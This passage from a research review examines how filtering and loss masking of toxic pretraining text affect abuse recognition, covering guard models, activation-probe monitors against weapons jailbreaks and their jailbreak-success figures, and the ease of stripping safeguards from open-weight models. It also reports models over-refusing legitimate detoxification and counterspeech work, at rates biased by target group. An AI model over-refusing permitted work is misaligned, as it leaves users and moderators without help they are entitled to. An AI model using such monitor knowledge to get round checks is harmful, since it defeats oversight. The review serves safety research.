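In the toxicity experiment, the models were trained on the toxic text only at the very end. Wang and colleagues expect larger gains in recognition from adding it throughout training, and treat their result as a minimum. That is plausible, because a model trained on abuse from the beginning has more time to build on it. But late text may have an unusually strong effect. Kosireddy and Lucas cite research showing that models memorize more of the text they are trained on late. If early exposure strengthens recognition, it could also strengthen generation through the abusive sentences that the classifier misses.

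The experiment used one model of about a billion parameters. Masking may work better in larger models, because Wu and colleagues found that the loss on later tokens, the main way masked text can teach a model anything, matters more as models grow. But larger models are also better at filling gaps in what they have learned to write, so they may need less help to produce an insult. Neither effect has been measured for masked toxic text.

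Recognition here meant separating toxic comments from harmless ones, which is the easiest of the relevant tasks. Rathi and Radford's filtered models passed a similar test on medical text but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. If masking harms finer distinctions about abuse in the same way, Wang and colleagues' scores would not show it. Civil Comments has separate ratings for threats, insults and other categories, so anyone with the models could test this by fitting a probe to distinguish threats from insults.

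The models also never had to give a verdict or refuse a request. The TOFU results suggest that a model can use what it learns from masked text when it answers questions. But masking did not improve refusals when Rathi and Radford trained models to decline medical questions.

Nobody has tested these models with adversarial prompts or with fine-tuning designed to make them abusive. Wang and colleagues argue that a fair test requires training from scratch with control over the whole corpus. Otherwise, a successful attack might draw on abuse the model learned to write before the experiment. Such tests might lead to different conclusions, because a loss mask can have effects that appear only after further training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, the model trained with a masked marker behaved no better than the unmasked one until the researchers fine-tuned both on risky advice.

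### Loss masking in emails and corrupted text

Kosireddy and Lucas ran the closest independent test of whether masking stops a model from writing a given text. They put an invented email signature, with an address and telephone number, into 100 emails from the energy company Enron and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the collection, both normally and with masking. They gave each model the opening of the signature and sampled 100 continuations. The normally trained model completed the signature every time. It also wrote the signature in 47 percent of samples when the prompt was only a space. The model trained with masking never wrote it in either test.

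Zero in 100 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, but the contrast with normal training is far too large to be chance. The finding agrees with the TOFU result, and it came from random sampling instead of greedy decoding. But the task was much easier than suppressing abuse, because the signature was a single fixed text that appeared nowhere else and the researchers knew exactly which tokens to mask. Insults take countless forms, many appear in the training data outside the flagged sentences, and a classifier has to find them.

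Yuan and colleagues provide the closest independent evidence on how much a model can learn from context. In a further test with corrupted words, they separately varied how well each replacement fitted the text before it and the text after it. When replacements served only as context, those that fitted the preceding text better did slightly less harm if they also fitted the following text, and more harm if they didn't. A token's value as context therefore depends on the words after it. This supports the expectation that masking toxic text works best where people respond to the abuse, so the results from Reddit may not hold for sources where abuse goes unanswered.

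Researchers know less about what remains inside a model after masking. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes memorization of personal data that appears only in a model's inputs as largely unexplored. Kosireddy and Lucas have since followed up their email experiments in a paper on the programme of PrivateNLP (2026), a workshop on privacy in language processing. According to Yuan and colleagues, that paper found that a model's activations still encode the identity of the masked text. Masking therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can't write abuse, or that the ability would be hard to restore for someone with access to its weights.

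## Does pretraining exposure still matter for moderation and discussion in finished systems?

Most of the evidence on recognition comes from base models, some of them lightly fine-tuned. Developers of finished systems train the main model further on labelled examples and often add a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers as harmful or harmless. If a system can learn all it needs to know about abuse from these labels, it hardly matters that filtering left the base model worse at recognizing it. But if later training can only bring out distinctions that the base model already represents, the finished system will also be worse at recognizing abuse. Earlier results are mixed. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models stayed worse at detecting hate speech after long fine-tuning, but a short round of instruction tuning raised the probe scores of every model that Wang and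 colleagues tested.

In current guard models, the labelled data seems to matter more than the base model for simply deciding whether a text is harmful. This is less clear for classifiers that read the main model's activations. And most guard models can't help an assistant explain a slur or rewrite an abusive post.

### How developers build and use guard models

A guard model is usually an ordinary language model with extra training. The developer writes a policy that defines what counts as harmful, collects prompts and answers, labels them under the policy, and fine-tunes the model to output the label. Google's guard, which *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes, reads a policy and a text and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text violates the policy. A program turns the probabilities of the two words into a score:

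score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The developer can then set a threshold to suit the application.

An application typically runs the guard twice, on the user's prompt and on the model's answer, and replaces the answer with a refusal if either is flagged. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, tested their guard this way with the chat model Tulu 2. Of 2,000 harmful prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards, 79.8 percent succeeded without a guard and 2.4 percent succeeded with it. Refusals of 250 harmless prompts written in the same style rose from none to one (0.4 percent).

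Guards differ widely in how much labelled data they use. For ShieldGemma, Google used language models to write most of a pool of 134,000 examples. The researchers narrowed this to 15,000, favouring examples that an earlier Gemma model was uncertain about. They paid three raters to label each one and trained on 10,500. Rao and colleagues used 86,759 examples and trained for about five hours on four processors. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports 1.19 million examples, including many machine-translated examples and labels that other Qwen models had voted on.

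The table gives the Qwen team's average F1 scores on seven English test sets for prompts and seven for answers. *ExpGuard* (2026) is the source for which base model Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses.

| Guard | Base model | Training examples | F1, prompts | F1, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Gemma 2 9B | 10,500 | 70.4 | 62.2 |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B | 86,759 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
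| Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen3 4B | 1.19 million | 89.3 | 83.7 |

The comparison favors Qwen3Guard because the Qwen team counted whichever of its two modes, strict or loose, did better on each test set. With a single mode throughout, the 4B version would average 85.6 or 86.2 on prompts, depending on the mode, which is about the same as WildGuard. ShieldGemma scored low partly because its policy is narrower. For example, one test set includes requests that infringe copyright, which is not among the six kinds of harm ShieldGemma covers. On a set of moderation examples from OpenAI that is closer to its policy, ShieldGemma scored 82.1 and WildGuard scored 72.1.

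Guards from 2026 have not improved much on these scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which uses a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA-Guard reached an overall F1 of 84.91, against 84.83 for WildGuard and 82.75 for Qwen3Guard. Progress has been clearer in efficiency. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a small classifier was competitive with guards 23 to 90 times its size and processed text 16 times as fast, though it still reacts too strongly to harmless uses of certain trigger words.

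According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy along with the text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. Because no single policy is built in, the developer can change the rules without retraining the model. The model is slower than an ordinary classifier, and OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

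### What the base model contributes

Rao and colleagues trained six base models on WildGuard's data to see how much the choice of base mattered. We know enough about the pretraining data of three of them to compare a less filtered model with two filtered ones. Meta didn't filter Llama 2's data for toxicity, while Google filtered Gemma's and the OLMo model was trained on the filtered Dolma corpus. All scores are F1.

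| Base model | Toxicity filter | Public tests, prompts | Public tests, answers | WildGuard's test, prompts | WildGuard's test, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No | 86.0 | 79.1 | 89.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Yes | 86.0 | 78.8 | 88.2 | 75.0 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | Yes | 85.9 | 79.7 | 88.4 | 76.2 |

Llama 2 led by about a point on WildGuard's own prompts but trailed OLMo on both sets of answers, so filtering made no consistent difference. Changing the labelled data had a much larger effect. Meta's first Llama Guard, built from Llama 2 7B with about 13,000 examples, averaged 74.4 on the public prompt tests. The same base model trained on WildGuard's data averaged 86.0, though some of that gain may be because WildGuard's training data shares sources with some of the tests.

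The comparison can't show that filtering is harmless. The three base models also differ in architecture, training length and everything else about their data, and any of these differences could hide an effect of filtering. The difference in exposure may also have been small, because Llama 2's unfiltered corpus contained little toxic text and Dolma's filter used a lenient threshold. Most of the test prompts are requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a crime, rather than abuse. None of the tests resembles DynaHate, on which Longpre and colleagues found their largest losses. A cleaner experiment would take two base models that differ only in filtering, train both as guards on the same labels, and test them on deceptive hate speech like that in DynaHate.

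The choice of base mattered more in *CompanionSafe* (2026), a paper on a guard for conversations with AI companions. The researchers fine-tuned three models of the same size on identical data and measured macro-F1, which is F1 averaged over the classes. Llama Guard 3 scored 68.3, the general-purpose Qwen3 8B scored 64.0, and Qwen3Guard 8B scored 59.5. The two Qwen models share their pretraining, so the 4.6-point gap between them must have arisen later or by chance. That gap is slightly larger than the one between Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3 8B. Earlier training as a guard may have made Qwen3Guard harder to adapt to a new task, but the researchers used only one random seed.

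The gpt-oss-safeguard models show more clearly what later training can add, because OpenAI fine-tuned them from its gpt-oss models and tested both in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The hardest test required a model to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss model succeeded on 32.5 percent of texts and its safeguard version on 46.3 percent. On OpenAI's older moderation set, F1 rose from 80.4 to 82.9, and on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot, it rose from 76.7 to 79.3. The original model could therefore still learn to classify harmful text more accurately. OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, particularly hazardous biology, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). A model pretrained on filtered data can evidently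 become a competent moderator, though there is no unfiltered gpt-oss to compare it with.

Guards also need surprisingly few labels. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes guards that reason before they answer, trained from Llama 3.1 8B on varying amounts of WildGuard's data. Performance improved rapidly between 1,000 and 2,500 examples and levelled off after about 5,000. A few thousand examples can't teach a model what every insult, stereotype and veiled threat means. They probably teach it which of the things it already understands the policy forbids. If so, most of the understanding comes from pretraining, and the small number of labels needed doesn't show that labels can make up for gaps in it.

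If that is right, guards should be weakest where their labels are sparse and their base model knows little. Some evidence fits this prediction. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that WildGuard's F1 on harmful answers fell from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode fell only from 78.4 to 77.2. Qwen3Guard had Arabic examples in its labelled data as well as a different base model, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. Google warns in *ShieldGemma* that its guard may miss harm that depends on cultural context. It also says that swapping one identity group for another in a sentence can change the guard's label, often because of biases in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning did not remove those biases, even though the researchers added examples with the groups swapped.

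### Classifiers that read the main model's activations

A separate guard has its own weights, so filtering the main model's pretraining data can't weaken it. A classifier that uses the main model's activations lacks this protection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, designed to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

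The system uses a linear probe that reads activations from all the main model's layers and, at every token, scores how harmful the exchange has become. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a refusal. They also gave the most weight to the positions with the highest harm scores. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to score harmless openings as harmful because some answers that began that way later turned harmful.

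The main attraction of a probe is that it adds little computation, because it reuses activations that the main model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

Researchers tested a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain weapons information. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of a sample of ordinary conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the smallest separate classifier and almost as many as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. The mistakes of the probe and the Haiku classifier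 overlapped less than those of the two separate classifiers, so the activations seem to carry some information that a classifier reading only the text doesn't use.

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a Haiku classifier. The two scores then count almost equally:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

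In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single Haiku-sized classifier that checked everything. About 198,000 attack attempts revealed one serious vulnerability. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares linear and more complex probes with language-model classifiers, so Anthropic isn't the only company pursuing this approach.

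With this design, the main model's representations matter again, because a probe can't find a distinction that the model doesn't compute. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available data and found that more examples didn't help. The activations may have been the limit, or the linear classifier may have been too simple to learn more. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Probes on Rathi and Radford's filtered models had similar trouble telling two medical specialties apart.

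These results concern weapons, and Cunningham and colleagues did not compare filtered and unfiltered models. For toxic text, the nearest evidence comes from Welbl and colleagues, who measured a modest drop in a probe's score after their strictest filter. Such a drop would matter more to a developer who planned to detect abuse with a probe than to one with a separate guard. A second-stage classifier wouldn't fully compensate, because it checks only the exchanges that the probe passes to it.

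### Refusing to work with hateful text

An assistant may need to rewrite, translate, summarize or explain hateful text for someone with a good reason to ask. It can fail because it doesn't understand the text or because post-training has made it refuse. Filtering the pretraining data could cause only the first kind of failure.

In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to "detoxify" hateful and offensive posts while keeping their meaning. This request is legitimate because it aims to remove the abuse. The posts came from three English datasets with about 47,000 entries in total. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, judged the replies. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined or if it rewrote the post but added unnecessary moral advice, so the refusal rates overstate how often users received no rewrite.

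Refusal rates ranged from 2.7 percent for Qwen3 30B on one dataset to 32.5 percent for Mixtral on another, HateXplain. Mixtral was evidently able to do the task, since it had the lowest rate of any model on the third dataset, at 3.7 percent. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from HateXplain's many explicit references to social groups. Swearing mattered less, as only about 20 percent of the refused HateXplain posts contained swear words, though refused posts tended to score higher for toxicity than the average post.

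To find out which targets set off refusals, Im and colleagues calculated a bias ratio for each type of group:

bias ratio = share of refused posts that mention the type / share of all posts that mention it

A ratio of 1 means that the models refused such posts as often as other posts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. An organization that used these models to clean up abuse would therefore help some targets less than others. Pretraining filters that remove text about minorities have a similar bias, but safety training probably caused this one.

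The researchers' remedy supports that explanation. They translated English posts into Chinese, the language with the lowest refusal rate, had the models detoxify them in Chinese, and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.78 to 1.09 percent. Translation into Chinese can't give a model knowledge about English abuse that it lacked, so most of the refusals must have had another cause. Im and colleagues report that toxicity scores and swearing stayed close to those of the original posts, so translation probably hadn't softened the text. But a low refusal rate doesn't mean the rewriting was good. The study also tested only rewriting, and its models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, are well behind the best models of 2026.

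Refusals can also distort research. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked language models to edit posts written by people, but the models refused to edit some that contained hate speech. The researchers had to use another model to detect these refusals and exclude them, so the results don't cover the hate speech that the models wouldn't edit.

A good test of how models discuss harmful text has to separate refusal from milder reluctance. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examines conversations about restricted books with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and scores refusals, content warnings and hedging separately. Its automatic labels matched human labels 94 percent of the time in a sample. A similar test for hateful messages could also score whether the model's explanation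 was correct, which would reveal gaps in knowledge that refusal rates can't detect.

Some mistakes look more like failures of understanding. Someone who calls a neighbour a slur uses the word, while someone who reports the incident only mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that language models often missed this difference and so misclassified counterspeech, in which people quote a hateful or false claim to reject it. A moderation system that makes this mistake silences people who object to abuse.

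Prompts that taught the distinction between use and mention reduced these errors, so the models must already have encoded some of the necessary information without using it. The remaining errors could come from gaps in pretraining, later training or ambiguous posts. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the same examples to a model before and after post-training and fit a probe to each version. If the probe can separate use from mention but the finished model misclassifies the same examples, the fault lies in how the model uses the information it encodes.

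Guards can make the confusion worse. ShieldGemma's policy for prompts forbids those that contain hate speech as well as those that ask for it. A moderator who pastes in a hateful comment and asks what it means could break this rule, and an application that enforced it would block the request before it reached the main model. The most cautious guards also block many other harmless prompts. In the Tulu 2 experiment by Rao and colleagues, an Nvidia guard set to treat doubtful cases as harmful raised refusals of harmless prompts from zero to 16 percent. Llama Guard 3 and 4 rarely make this mistake, scoring 94.8 and 93.2 percent on a test of over-refusal, but *Safety Reconstructed* reports that they are worse than other guards at detecting harm.

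### Who can delegate recognition

A platform that moderates users' posts can leave most of the work to a guard model, because it mainly needs a verdict on each post. The volume of posts makes computing costs important. OpenAI manages them by using small classifiers to select content for a slower reasoning model to examine. It says this reasoning has used up to 16 percent of total compute in some recent launches. A platform with settled rules and many labeled examples could instead use a small dedicated classifier.

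The platform may also owe users a reason for removing a post, and delegating that explanation to a guard model is less reliable. A guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, which a moderator can check. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the policy the model was given. OpenAI also advises against using the model as a chatbot, so it can't replace an assistant that can discuss a post with the person who wrote it.

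A general assistant's main model has to recognize harmful text itself. Users ask what a phrase implies, how to answer a threatening letter or why a joke is racist, and a label of "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't answer them. The developer could pass such questions to a second model with more exposure to abuse, but that only moves the toxic text to another training run and requires the developer to maintain two models.

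Building guards also depends on models that can write harmful text. The Qwen team needed examples of unsafe answers to train Qwen3Guard. Its safety-trained models rarely produced them, so it used a base model, Qwen2.5 72B, that had not been through that training. If developers filtered the training data of every base model so well that none could write convincing abuse, they would have to get such examples from people instead. Guards in turn affect what later models learn. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which adds comments on safety to pretraining text, used the smallest Qwen3Guard to label its data for safety, so whatever that guard misses or wrongly flags can influence the next model's pretraining.

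Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have the least control over whether a guard that recognizes harmful text stays attached to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such releases can't be reversed and that their safeguards are easier to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards by stage, from choosing the training data to monitoring the model after release. A guard is added at deployment, which the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't run. Filtering the training data happens much earlier and affects the weights themselves, so it is more attractive to these developers than to a company that serves its own model.

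But people also build guards from open-weight models. All the guards in the first table started as one, and someone who wants to detect abuse in a neglected language or a new online community will probably start from one too. Mild filtering may do these users little harm, if the similar scores of WildGuard's different bases are a fair indication. Filtering as heavy as the strictest setting of Longpre and colleagues could leave them with a worse base that would take a lot of extra training to repair. A developer can reduce this conflict by releasing a guard alongside a filtered model, as long as the guard's own base was pretrained on enough abusive text for the guard to recognize abuse, though whoever downloads the two can still choose not to run the guard.
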